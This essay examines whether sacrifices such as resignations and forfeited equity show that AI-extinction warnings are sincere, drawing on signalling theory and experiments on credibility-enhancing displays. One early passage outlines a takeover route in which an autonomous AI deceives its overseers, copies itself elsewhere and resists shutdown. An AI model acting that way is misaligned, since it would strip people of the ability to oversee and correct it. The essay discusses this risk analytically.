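# Does personal sacrifice show that AI-risk advocates mean what they say?

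## The accusation of insincerity and what it claims

Many people who build or study AI warn that it could cause human extinction. Critics often reply that these people do not believe their own warnings, and challenge them to prove otherwise by quitting a job, giving up money or putting themselves at risk. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and posted on X that the people building AI earnestly think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before his equity would have vested.

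Technology firms often promise staff equity, or shares in the company, as part of their pay. Employees own the shares only once they vest, and forfeit them by leaving before that date. Coxon's resignation therefore raised, in a clear form, the general question of whether giving something up shows that a speaker means the warning. The answer depends on what critics are accusing the speaker of, and they make at least four different accusations, often together.

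### The warning and the numbers people put on it

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but never again control what happens to them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes two broad routes from AI to catastrophe. People might use AI to design biological weapons or to cripple the infrastructure a country depends on. Or an autonomous system might deceive its overseers, copy itself elsewhere and resist attempts to shut it down. Researchers worry most about AI systems improving AI faster than humans can understand or contain.

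People in the field state their level of worry as a p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend (alignment science), puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning computer scientist, has given 10% to 20% for extinction from AI, with no deadline. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which may or may not include extinction. These figures are estimates of different events over different periods, so they can't be used to rank the three men by pessimism.

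We can't judge whether someone's conduct fits a belief without knowing what the belief is. Someone who sees a one-in-ten chance of extinction this decade has different reasons to change jobs or stop saving from someone who expects something bad at some point. Axios also notes that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while almost nobody would board a plane at those odds. A listener who thinks of the plane and then sees the researcher calmly carrying on as usual may decide that the researcher is lying, when the researcher may have meant only that the risk is very uncertain.

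### Who gives the warning

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence call to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Other signatories included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible, as well as climate scientists, philosophers and a member of the US Congress. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers checked signatures by email or personal contact, and Meta's leaders had not signed.

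Executives and scientists had now signed the same warning, so anyone who trusts Hinton's signature and doubts Altman's must be reacting to something about the two men. Signing also committed nobody to anything. The sentence contains no probability, date or promise to stop building, so someone with a p(doom) of 1% could sign it as comfortably as someone at 90%.

The people who give this warning differ in what they stand to gain or lose by it. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that some of their executives called for a slowdown in the days after Coxon's post. An executive's warning can make the company's product sound powerful, but it can also lead to restrictions on it. In September 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic was weeks away from a stock-market listing that could value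 it at $2 trillion, so a great deal of money might depend on either effect.

Company staff share in the gains through their equity, have less say over what the company does, and may damage their standing with an employer by speaking out. They sometimes speak together, which presumably lowers the risk for each person. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, so the categories of staff and executives overlap.

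Hinton, an emeritus professor in Toronto, and Bengio, a professor in Montreal, are independent of these companies, and their university posts do not depend on any AI company's valuation. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reports that both joined some 400 scientists in October 2026 in calling for an international AI regulator. But they still have interests. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, writes that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to the work of LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Governments would have less reason to fund such work if they thought the danger imaginary, so a determined sceptic could find a motive there too.

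Activists campaign to restrict or stop the development of the most powerful AI systems. One of the best known is Nate Soares, who co-wrote the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In September 2026 the news site Zeteo published an essay by him as the opposing view to Marx's *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026). Activists have no product to sell to investors, but they do need attention and donations. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus guesses that the people he calls "Doomers" have raised perhaps close to a billion dollars. He gives the figure in passing and without a source, so it is best read as a sign of how suspicious he is.

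### Four accusations

A speaker is sincere when they say what they believe, so calling a warning insincere should mean that the speaker doesn't believe it. Critics often mean something else, and their accusations are hard to tell apart because people make several in the same sentence. For example, Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports critics as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI hype their products both to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that favours them.

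The first accusation is that the warning is marketing. On 9 October 2026 Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that the "doomsday handwringing" of Coxon, Amodei and others helps to sell AI, "intentional or not". Executives who warn of extinction only to attract investors are insincere, but a warning can attract investors even when the executives believe it. Richard Seymour also argues that the warnings help to sell AI in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He calls them "criti-hype", a term for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it, but says he does not doubt the good faith of Coxon and Hubinger. A personal sacrifice can answer the charge that someone is warning only to attract investors, but it can't answer the claim that the warning attracts them. Serazio counts Coxon among the people helping to sell AI even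 though Coxon had given up his shares, and a dramatic resignation might even make the marketing more effective.

Critics also call the warning a bid for favourable regulation, aimed at lawmakers instead of investors. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends the rules, or the regulator, to its own advantage. Sacks blamed Anthropic for state rules that he said were damaging start-ups. He was still accusing the company of regulatory capture in August 2026, after leaving the post, according to Fortune (2026).

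The suspicion that AI-risk advocates want regulation in order to shut out competitors fits executives much better than anyone else, since a retired professor has no competitors to shut out. A company that feared its own product would ask for rules and might well prefer ones that suited it, so asking for favorable rules doesn't show whether the company believes its warnings. Evidence of bad faith would have to be more specific, such as a company lobbying for rules that hurt its rivals and against rules that would reduce the danger it describes.

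A third group of critics looks at advocates' private lives. Matt Ball complained in his blog post *No one truly believes in God ... or the Singularity* (2026) that none of the "AI End-Time Doomers have actually changed their lives". The economist Tyler Cowen had already raised a narrower version of this complaint in Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), where he discussed asking such people whether they are "short the market", meaning whether they have bet that share prices will fall.

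Ball argues that AI-risk advocates don't believe what they say, because they don't live as believers would. His argument depends on a premise about how a believer would live, and critics who assert that premise have different conduct in mind. Ball expects advocates to change their lives, while Cowen asks how they invest. The accusation can apply to any advocate, from a chief executive to an unpaid campaigner, because it doesn't require a commercial motive.

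Some critics accept that the speaker believes the warning but object to what he or she does next. Marcus wrote on 10 September 2026 that many people at AI companies have "come up with justifications" for continuing to work on a technology they think dangerous. Bengio admits that for years he did something similar, minimising his colleagues' arguments and "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could go on with the work he loved.

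Bengio's excuse changed what he believed, because he told himself that the danger was remote and that others would fix it in time. Other people still believe in the danger but excuse their conduct, for instance by reasoning that someone worse will build the technology if they stop. Coxon described both patterns, as Calcalistech reported. He wrote that many staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized" the stakes, whereas those at Anthropic understand them but are caught in a race. Bengio adds that, in his view, the chief executives do not act like leaders "who truly believe they have a choice". On that reading, they believe in the danger but no longer believe they can do anything about it.

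Some reasons for staying may be good. Bengio grants that there are real ones, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack. Proof of sincerity would not show which reasons are good, because people can sincerely believe bad arguments.

The complaint about private life and the complaint about excuses can't both be right about the same person at the same time. Saying that an Anthropic engineer must be pretending because she does not live as if the danger were real denies that she believes in it, while saying that she makes excuses for staying assumes that she does. A critic who switches between these complaints, and adds the marketing charge when needed, can explain away anything she does. If she stays, the critic can say she is pretending or rationalising, and if she leaves, the critic can call it publicity. The critic therefore has to choose one accusation before anyone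 can say what a sacrifice proves.

### From a cost to the truth of a warning

Suppose the critic says specifically that the speaker does not believe the warning, and the speaker then gives something up. People who find this sacrifice persuasive usually infer from it that the speaker believes the warning, then that the speaker can be trusted, and then that the warning is true. Only the first conclusion is about the speaker's state of mind. The second is about credibility, which is how far an audience thinks a speaker honest and competent enough to believe. The third is about accuracy, which is whether the claim itself is true, and a sincere speaker can get that wrong.

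Any one of the three steps can fail while the other two hold. For example, a woman might tell her neighbours that the tap water in their street contains lead and spend forty dollars a week on bottled water.

- **Cost to belief.** She may buy the bottles because she likes the taste. Her neighbours would trust her if they thought she was afraid of the tap, and she is usually right about such things, but the forty dollars is no evidence that she is afraid of it.
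- **Belief to credibility.** She may buy the bottles out of real fear, and her neighbours may see that she does. They remember three earlier scares that came to nothing, so they accept that she means it and go on drinking. This time the water does contain lead, and they would have done well to trust her.
- **Credibility to accuracy.** She may be afraid, and her neighbours may trust her because she is honest and works as a plumber. She has misread the test kit, and the water is fine.

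Marcus's response to Coxon accepts only part of this chain. He treats Coxon's post as useful testimony about what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, and he accepts that at least some of them are sincere. But he argues that there is less reason to trust their knowledge of the world outside their technical field, and he concludes that AI is not going to kill everyone by 2030. The shares Coxon forfeited don't count against this argument, because they could only be evidence of sincerity, which Marcus has already conceded.

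The Axios journalists who covered the resignation had spoken with dozens of people inside the companies, who sounded "increasingly spooked". They judged it reckless not to take such people seriously, even while calling the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". Fear alone would be weak support for that judgement, but they had a better reason: insiders see models before the public does. That reason bears on competence, though, and it applies equally to a researcher who quits and a colleague who stays, because both have seen the same models.

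Critics who demand a sacrifice often make the same inferences in reverse. They reason that the speaker has given up nothing, so doesn't believe the warning, so deserves no trust, so there is no danger. The last step is the weakest. Suppose the person warning the neighbours about lead in their water sells filters, has never tested the tap and doesn't care what is in it. The neighbours have good reason to distrust him, but his motives don't affect whether the water contains lead, so they would still need to test it.

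## How a cost can separate believers from pretenders

The woman who spent forty dollars a week on bottled water may have feared the tap water or may have liked the taste of bottled, and her neighbours couldn't tell which from the money alone. Since the 1970s, economists and biologists have studied problems like theirs, in which one party knows something about itself that another party can't observe, and might gain by misreporting it. These researchers were thinking of job applicants, peacocks and governments, but their theory also applies to people who warn about AI, because an audience can't observe a belief either.

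### When words are enough

Economists call a statement cheap talk when making it requires the same sacrifice whether or not the speaker believes it. Cheap talk can still carry a good deal of information. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine an applicant, Sally, and a firm with two vacancies, one demanding and one easy. If Sally is able, she will enjoy the demanding job and find the easy one dull, but otherwise the demanding job will overwhelm her. A lie would put her in the wrong job, so when the firm asks about her ability, she tells the truth and the firm believes her.

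They then change the example so that the demanding job pays better and the firm finds performance hard to monitor. Sally now wants that job regardless of her ability, so she will claim to be able either way, and the firm learns nothing from her claim.

An engineer who tells a colleague that a model looks dangerous, and asks for help testing it, is in the first Sally's position. If she thought the model was harmless, she would just be wasting an afternoon for both of them. A chief executive is in the second Sally's position if the critics are right that fear of AI attracts investors, because he would then want to sound frightened whatever he believed. In that case, we couldn't tell from his words alone that he was sincere, even if he was.

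Many speakers fall in between and want to mislead their audience only slightly. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that such a speaker can credibly report a range but not an exact value. Suppose, for illustration, that an advocate's real estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction this century is equally likely to be any value from 0% to 100%, and that she wants her audience to believe it is 10 points higher. If the audience marks down her figure to allow for this, she can raise the figure to compensate, so exact figures become useless.

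Two vaguer messages, "below 30%" and "above 30%", can still be credible. The audience guesses the middle of whichever range it hears, 15% for the first and 65% for the second. An advocate whose real figure is 20% would like the audience to think 30%. A guess of 15% is 15 points from that target and a guess of 65% is 35 points away, so she picks the lower message, which is true. If she wanted the audience's guess to be 25 points or more above her real figure, no dividing line would give her reason to always choose the true message, and the audience would learn nothing from what she said. She can convey more when her interests are closer to the audience's.

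Game theory always allows an outcome in which listeners ignore everything a speaker says, but Farrell and Rabin call that outcome absurd when the speaker has no reason to lie. They argue that real listeners start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. They add that people seem to lie less than the theory predicts. So a critic can't dismiss a warning just because the speaker gave up nothing to make it. The critic needs a reason to think this speaker would say the same thing without believing it.

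### Why the cost has to fall unequally

When a speaker has a reason to pretend, an act may be more convincing than words. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer could tell able applicants from less able ones when all of them would claim to be able. In his example, an able worker is worth 2 to the employer and a less able one is worth 1. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else. Each unit of education, counting effort as well as money, costs a less able worker 1 and an able worker 0.5.

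Suppose the employer asks for 1.5 units of education. That costs an able applicant 0.75 and raises her wage by 1, so she gets it. It would cost a less able applicant 1.5 for the same increase, so he doesn't. The employer can now tell them apart perfectly, even though the education in this example teaches nothing useful.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 units gives the employer the same information. Raising it from 1.1 to 1.9 only hurts able applicants, whose cost rises from 0.55 to 0.95. If the requirement is below 1, everybody meets it, and if it is above 2, nobody does. Spence's "critical assumption" is that the signal costs less for people who have the hidden quality. Without that difference, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing, however high the cost.

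He also notes that an act can reveal one quality without revealing another. Losing $1 million is much easier for somebody who has $20 million, so giving up money over AI may be better evidence of wealth than of sincerity.

Biologists reached a similar idea. Zahavi (1975), in *Mate Selection*, suggested that a peacock's long tail plumes attract females because they endanger him. They make him easier for predators to see and may make it harder for him to escape, so only the best males can carry them and survive. Zahavi called such a trait a handicap and argued that it prevents bluffing. Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, modelled the idea mathematically. In his model, the signal fails if it costs nothing or if it costs good and bad males the same.

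Many biologists took this to mean that signals are honest because they are costly. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that these biologists misread Grafen's model. In the model, a weak male signals honestly because exaggerating would cost him more than he gained. That is different from the cost of a strong male's honest display, which Penn and Számadó conclude is neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, then built a model in which an honest signal can have any cost for an honest sender, including a negative one, which means the sender benefits from the act itself before anyone responds to it.

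Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) argue in *A general signalling theory* that biologists should reject Zahavi's principle altogether, though many textbooks still teach it. An observer of AI researchers doesn't need to settle this dispute, because Grafen and his critics agree that for a signal to be reliable, sending it must be less worthwhile for a pretender than for an honest sender.

A resignation can therefore be good evidence of belief even when it doesn't feel like a sacrifice. For example, a researcher might come to dread her work at an AI company because she thinks it may kill people, and feel only relief when she leaves. If a colleague who didn't share her fear would have hated to leave such a well-paid job, her leaving is good evidence of the fear. A critic might say that her resignation proves nothing because she gave up nothing she wanted, but her fear is the reason she no longer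 wanted the job.

### The condition for telling believers from pretenders

The same reasoning gives a test for any sacrifice by someone who warns about AI. Compare a believer, who thinks the warning is true, with a pretender, who repeats it without believing it. Both gain something if the audience believes them, such as trust or influence. Call that gain r. The believer also gains something from acting on the belief, for instance because she stops helping to build a thing she fears, or becomes free to campaign against it. Call that v. The pretender gets no v. A sacrifice separates the two when both of these conditions hold:

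- The believer acts, because r + v is at least as large as the cost to the believer.
- The pretender abstains, because r is smaller than the cost to the pretender.

Psychologists call an act a credibility-enhancing display if it would be costly to someone who did not hold the professed belief. The second condition sets how costly the act would have to be for that person.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an employee would forfeit shares worth $1 million by resigning, and would gain trust and attention worth $300,000 to her. She would lose $700,000 overall, whether or not she believes what she says. A pretender would therefore stay, while a believer would resign only if something else made up the difference.

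Money is worth less to people who may not live to spend it, and this closes part of the gap. If she sees a 20% chance that AI kills everyone before she would use the money, $1 million is worth only $800,000 to her, which closes $200,000 of the gap. The remaining $500,000 has to come from v, so at a moderate p(doom), v accounts for most of the difference between a believer and a pretender. The discount would close the whole gap only if she put the chance of doom at 70% or more.

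Even the 20% figure is high for many people in this debate. Evan Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. Someone who shared that estimate would discount $1 million set aside for use in ten years by a little over $100,000, and would barely discount money meant for a house next spring. A critic who expects believers to treat their savings as worthless is therefore thinking of people who are nearly certain that doom will come soon.

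If the separation between believers and pretenders depends mostly on v, it matters what determines v, and belief in the danger is only part of that. The employee also has to think that leaving would achieve something, or at least feel that staying was wrong. Someone who fears extinction but expects to be replaced within a week may put v close to zero. Someone who thinks she makes the company safer from the inside would put it below zero. Both stay, and outsiders can't tell them from pretenders.

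The two conditions also explain why a bigger sacrifice isn't always a better test. If the shares were worth $50,000, the pretender would give them up for $300,000 worth of attention, and both types would leave. If they were worth $10 million, the pretender and almost every believer would stay. An audience watching that company would see almost nobody resign and would learn little about who was afraid.

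### Costs already paid and promises that bind later

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways in which leaders who threaten another state can show that they mean what they say. They can sink costs by paying in advance, as when they mobilise troops. Or they can tie their hands by making sure that they will suffer later if they back down, usually because their own public would punish them. An employee who forfeits shares has sunk a cost, because the shares are gone whatever she does next.

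In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they tie their hands with a promise or sink costs. On average they do better by tying their hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war, because they bear the cost of a promise only if they break it, whereas they bear a sunk cost whatever happens. Fearon cautions that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in his model doesn't hold in every real case.

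Jacob Coxon's decision to leave Anthropic two months before his equity vested was mostly a sunk cost, since nothing he does now will bring the shares back. An employee could instead tie her hands by announcing that she will resign if her company releases a model that has failed its own safety tests. The promise carries little risk for her if she means it, but a pretender who intends to stay whatever happens risks public embarrassment. The promise works only if its trigger is specific and people will remember it. "I will leave if this ever becomes too dangerous" does not bind the speaker, because the speaker decides what counts as too dangerous.

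Companies and governments can make promises of this kind too. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, has applied the idea of costly signals to AI. It counts a pledge as a costly signal if breaking it would harm the party that made it politically, financially or in reputation.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's pair. Instalment costs are paid over time whatever happens, like the lower salary of someone who leaves a frontier company for a charity. Reducible costs are paid up front, but the person can earn them back by following through. For example, a programmer who pays for her own retraining in AI safety recovers the fees only if she goes on to work in the field. A single decision often combines several kinds of cost. *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024) reviewed the examples of sunk costs that international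 relations scholars give and found almost no clear-cut cases.

A resignation also usually combines several kinds of cost. The lost shares are a sunk cost, and the lower pay is a cost that arrives in instalments. A public explanation partly ties the person's hands, because returning to the same work a year later would look foolish. Someone who resigns without explanation loses just as much money but can change course more easily.

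Experiments give mixed evidence on whether audiences read these costs as the theory recommends. Quek told 1,707 American adults about a fictional country that threatens war over a piece of territory, and set the cost of the threat at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. A high cost of any of the four kinds made the threat more credible. A low cost did so only when the country could recover it by carrying out the threat. In an earlier experiment of Quek's, players assigned a strong resolve were more likely to sink costs, but their opponents were no more likely to give way after seeing them do it. By contrast, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) found in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* that both sunk costs and tied hands changed how members of the Israeli parliament and the public judged resolve.

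These participants were judging whether a state would carry out a threat, which is quite different from judging whether a scientist believes her own warning. Still, the mixed results suggest that an act can be informative without persuading anyone.

### How far one resignation should change a mind

No real sacrifice sorts people as neatly as Spence's example does. Some believers stay because they have children to support, and occasionally a pretender leaves for unrelated reasons. An observer therefore has to estimate the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely a sincere person is to make the sacrifice than an insincere one.

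The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 employees of AI companies have warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction, and half of them are sincere. An observer who knows nothing else about one of these employees should put the chance that she is sincere at 50%. Over some period, 4% of the sincere employees and 0.2% of the insincere ones quit before their shares vest. That is 20 sincere people and one insincere person, so the observer should now be about 95% confident that any one of those who quit is sincere.

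The likelihood ratio is 20, because 4% is twenty times 0.2%, and it does not depend on how much the quitters gave up. If the shares doubled in value and half as many people of each type quit, the rates would fall to 2% and 0.1%. The ratio would still be 20, and the observer should still be 95% confident that a quitter is sincere.

Now suppose that quitting makes people famous, and that 2% of the insincere employees quit for the fame. Ten of them leave alongside the 20 sincere ones, so an observer should be only about 67% confident that any given quitter is sincere. Each sincere quitter has given up just as much as before, for the same reasons, but quitting is now weaker evidence of her sincerity because more insincere employees do it too.

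In the original version, 480 sincere and 499 insincere employees stay. An observer who learns that someone has not quit should lower the chance that the person is sincere from 50% to about 49%. Quitting is strong evidence of sincerity, but staying is hardly evidence of insincerity, because 96% of the sincere employees also stay. Even if no insincere employee ever quit, the chance that someone who stayed is sincere would still be about 49%.

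A critic who says "if you believed that, you would quit" must be assuming different numbers. The table compares the critic's assumption with the two versions above. It also includes a much easier act, signing an open letter that the employer has approved.

| Invented case | Sincere people who do it | Insincere people who do it | Chance of sincerity if someone does it | Chance of sincerity if someone doesn't |
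|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting before vesting | 4% | 0.2% | 95% | 49% |
| Quitting when it brings fame | 4% | 2% | 67% | 49% |
| Quitting, as the critic imagines it | 90% | 0.2% | nearly 100% | 9% |
| Signing an approved letter | 90% | 50% | 64% | 17% |

If nine in ten sincere people would quit, as the critic assumes, then staying is strong evidence of insincerity. But the critic has to argue for that assumption before using it. Signing the letter, unlike resigning, shows little, because half of the pretenders sign too. Refusing to sign is quite revealing, because a believer has hardly any reason to refuse. A critic looking for evidence of insincerity would do better to ask which easy things an advocate has declined to do than to ask why she hasn't ruined herself.

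The critic could also reply that the advocate has passed up many sacrifices, and that the small doubts add up. They do if the refusals are independent. Declining ten chances to make a sacrifice as rare as the one in the first row would then lower the figure from 50% to about 40%. In practice, the refusals usually share a cause. An engineer who thinks she does more good by staying at her company will decline to quit this year and next year for the same reason, so the second refusal adds almost no evidence to the first.

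The observer's starting estimate also matters. Someone who gave the employee a 10% chance of being sincere should raise that to about 69% after she resigns in the first version, but only to 18% in the version with fame. Two reasonable people can therefore agree about how informative her resignation is and still disagree about whether she means what she says.

Real observers have to guess these rates. In Spence's model, employers eventually learn how productive each worker is and correct any wrong beliefs about education. The public can rarely check what an AI researcher privately thought when she resigned, so if it reads too much or too little into resignations, nothing comparable will correct the mistake.

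### What breaks the signal

The example with fame shows how a hidden reward can stop a sacrifice from separating believers from pretenders. Spence made the same point in a footnote, saying that education may bring other benefits, such as status, which should be counted along with the wage. For someone leaving an AI company, the other benefits might be media attention, a better job elsewhere or the admiration of friends who already think the work is wrong. All of these increase r, and once r reaches the pretender's cost, he has as much reason to leave as to stay.

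A sincere researcher may dislike the attention she gets for resigning, but her resignation is still weaker evidence of sincerity if a pretender would have enjoyed that attention. Such rewards can also grow as an act becomes famous. People who resign in protest after many others have done so can better predict the response than the first person could. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), which examines how AI developers show good intentions, lists among its open problems how perverse incentives change a signal's meaning over time.

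A sacrifice also has to be real, and outsiders often can't check. The same work uses the word "fakeability" for how hard it is to send a signal without doing what it signals. Employment contracts are usually private, so a former employee can say he walked away from millions when most of his shares had already vested or the company had quietly agreed to let him keep them. Until somebody confirms the details, his account of what he lost is a statement that a pretender could make just as easily.

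Some costs are real but too small for the person to feel. A founder with $5 billion who gives $1 million to a safety charity gives up 0.02% of his fortune, and a pretender with the same fortune would do that for one favourable headline. The gift may impress a reader who earns $40,000 a year, but it doesn't separate believers from pretenders. Ranking sacrifices by dollar value also misses those that aren't financial. Spence counted time and psychological strain among the costs of a signal, and a young researcher who forfeits no shares may lose her closest friends and her professional standing by speaking out.

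People also give things up for reasons unrelated to the belief they profess. An engineer may leave because he is exhausted or can't stand his manager, and mention extinction on the way out because it sounds better. His wish to get away makes the loss easier to accept, just as fear does for a believer. What he does afterwards may help to tell the two apart. If he gives up $1 million in shares, citing the risk of extinction, and joins a rival frontier company a month later, he has lost as much money as a colleague who gives up the same shares and never builds AI again, but a quarrel with his manager explains his choice much better than fear of extinction does.

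## What experiments show about sacrifice, hypocrisy and trust

Signalling theory describes when an observer should infer belief from a sacrifice, but real audiences may not reason that way. Psychologists have tested how people respond to sacrifices, mostly with stories about solar panels, charities, religious observance and climate scientists. No participants judged someone who warns about AI, so the results may not apply to a researcher who quits an AI company. They do suggest that people can change their opinion of a speaker a lot but their opinion of the speaker's recommendations only a little.

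### Why people watch what a speaker does

In *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation, and religion*, Henrich (2009) imagines a man who believes that blue mushrooms make people sick but tells his neighbours they are tasty. Henrich argues that this deception would have been hard before humans had language, because people learned what to eat by watching others, so the man would have had to eat the mushrooms himself. Language made lying easier, and Henrich proposes that natural selection responded with "a kind of cultural immune system", which leads people to look for acts that a speaker would be unlikely to perform if he didn't believe what he was saying. Eating the mushroom is such an act, because a man would expect it to harm him unless he believed it was safe.

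Acts of this kind are called credibility-enhancing displays, or CREDs. Henrich's theory of them resembles signalling theory, since both depend on what a pretender would lose by performing the act. In Spence's signalling model, an employer works out which applicants are able and pays them more, but nobody's ability changes. In Henrich's theory, the observer adopts the belief. For example, he sees his neighbour eat a blue mushroom and starts eating them too. Henrich also treats the tendency to trust such acts as a fixed part of human psychology, whereas signalling theorists work out the observer's response from what he stands to gain.

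CREDs can therefore spread false beliefs. In Henrich's mathematical model, a group can settle into a stable state where everyone holds a belief and keeps up a burdensome practice that the belief seems to justify, because each person's practice helps to convince others. He uses the model to explain rituals such as firewalking and animal sacrifice, and he thinks martyrdom persuades people in the same way. A martyr's death is good evidence of his faith but not of his god's existence. If people learn about AI in the way Henrich describes, a resignation could convince them that the danger is real when it only shows that the researcher thinks so.

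Henrich supports the theory with older experiments on children. In 1975 Harper and Sanders visited children aged between 14 and 48 months at home and offered them an unfamiliar food. 25% of the children tasted it when the experimenter put it down and said "something to eat", and 75% did when she also ate some. In other experiments, children aged 5 to 11 watched somebody play a bowling game, then played it themselves and could put some of the tokens they won in a jar for poor children. Seeing the first player give made the children more generous, and the effect lasted for months, but hearing that player say that people ought to give had little or no effect.

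These results fit the theory, but a toddler who copies an adult may not be thinking about what the adult believes. Henrich himself calls the evidence only suggestive. A better test would measure or control what the audience thinks the speaker believes.

### The solar panel experiments

Between 2012 and 2015, the Solarize CT campaign encouraged homeowners in Connecticut to install solar panels. Each town had a volunteer "solar ambassador", often a local official, who organised outreach and urged neighbours to sign up at a group price before a deadline. Some ambassadors installed panels through the campaign themselves, but most did not. Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues compared the two groups to test Henrich's theory in *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods*. The version published in *Nature* in 2018 covers 58 towns and reports that ambassadors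 who installed panels through the campaign recruited 62.8% more residents than those who did not. A near-final draft gave a figure of 38% across 56 towns, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

Ambassadors who installed panels may have recruited more people because they were keener or lived in towns with better installers. To account for this, the researchers checked whether each ambassador's roof was suitable for panels, which depends on features such as shade, not on enthusiasm. Ambassadors with suitable roofs were much more likely to install. When the researchers used only the differences in installation that came from the roofs, they still found that installing led to more recruits.

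This makes it likely that installing the panels caused the extra recruitment, but it doesn't explain how. An ambassador who had installed panels could tell her neighbours how long it took and what the installer was like. They may have found that more useful than evidence that she was sincere.

Kraft-Todd and colleagues therefore ran three online experiments. In the first, 200 people read about the campaign and an ambassador who recommended it. One group read that he had installed panels himself, and the other that he hadn't. They all rated how likely they would be to install panels, from 1 to 7. The average was 5.06 in the first group and 3.97 in the second. This is a Cohen's d of 0.75, meaning that the difference between the averages was 0.75 times the typical spread of individual answers. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about the installer would give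 the higher rating roughly 70% of the time, compared with 50% if the ambassador's panels made no difference.

Participants also answered 12 questions about what the ambassador believed, and their answers statistically accounted for 97% of the effect. That figure could mislead, because someone who likes the idea of solar panels might both want them and assume the ambassador does too. So in a second experiment, with 399 people, the researchers controlled what participants knew about the ambassador's beliefs. Each participant read that they had accidentally overheard him speaking in confidence, either well or badly, about home solar power.

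| What participants learned about the ambassador | Average likelihood of installing (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Privately believes in solar | 5.20 |
| Privately doubts solar | 2.40 |
| Installed panels | 4.00 |
| Did not install panels | 3.60 |

The ambassador's private beliefs mattered far more (d = 1.86) than whether he had installed panels (d = 0.25). An ambassador who had no panels but privately believed in them scored 4.89, while one who had installed panels but privately doubted them scored 2.46. Participants seem to have wanted to know what the ambassador really thought, and in the first experiment his panels were their best clue. If they had mainly been punishing hypocrisy or copying a neighbour, the ambassador with panels should have scored higher than the one without.

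The researchers compared the two experiments and estimated that perceived belief explains 59% of the effect of installing. This estimate is more trustworthy than the 97% because it comes from assigning the belief at random. Other factors could explain the remaining 41%.

The small effect of the panels in the second experiment suggests that a sacrifice persuades people mainly when they are unsure what the speaker believes. If so, an AI insider's sacrifice would do little to sway someone like Gary Marcus, who already accepts that some insiders are sincere.

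In the third experiment, 1,206 people read about organisers promoting one of four less common habits: wearing a mask in public when ill, replacing a lawn with more sustainable plants, paying to offset the carbon from flights, or buying only used goods. Organisers who practised the habit were again more persuasive, but the effect was less than half as large as in the first experiment (d = 0.33). All three experiments measured what people said they would do, and only the field study counted people who installed anything.

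### Trusting someone without agreeing

People who hear AI warnings often reject the belief behind the sacrifice at first. Experiments on religion come closer to that situation than the solar campaign does. In *Costly signaling increases trust, even across religious affiliations* (2015), Hall and colleagues asked Christians how much they trusted various Muslims and Christians. Participants placed more trust in people who gave to religious charities or kept religious dietary rules, whichever religion those people belonged to.

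Chvaja, Lang and colleagues ran five studies on the pilgrimage to Santiago de Compostela, which people walk for religious and secular reasons. According to LEVYNA, a Czech laboratory for experimental research on religion, people who had walked a long way seemed more trustworthy, especially in a religious context.

A Christian who trusts a Muslim neighbour more because he keeps his dietary rules has learned that he takes his commitments seriously and will probably return what he borrows. She is no closer to believing in Islam. Someone who watches an engineer give up a fortune over AI might likewise decide that the engineer is principled and trust her with a secret, but still think she is wrong about extinction. In that case, only the first two of the three steps from a sacrifice to the truth of a warning would have succeeded.

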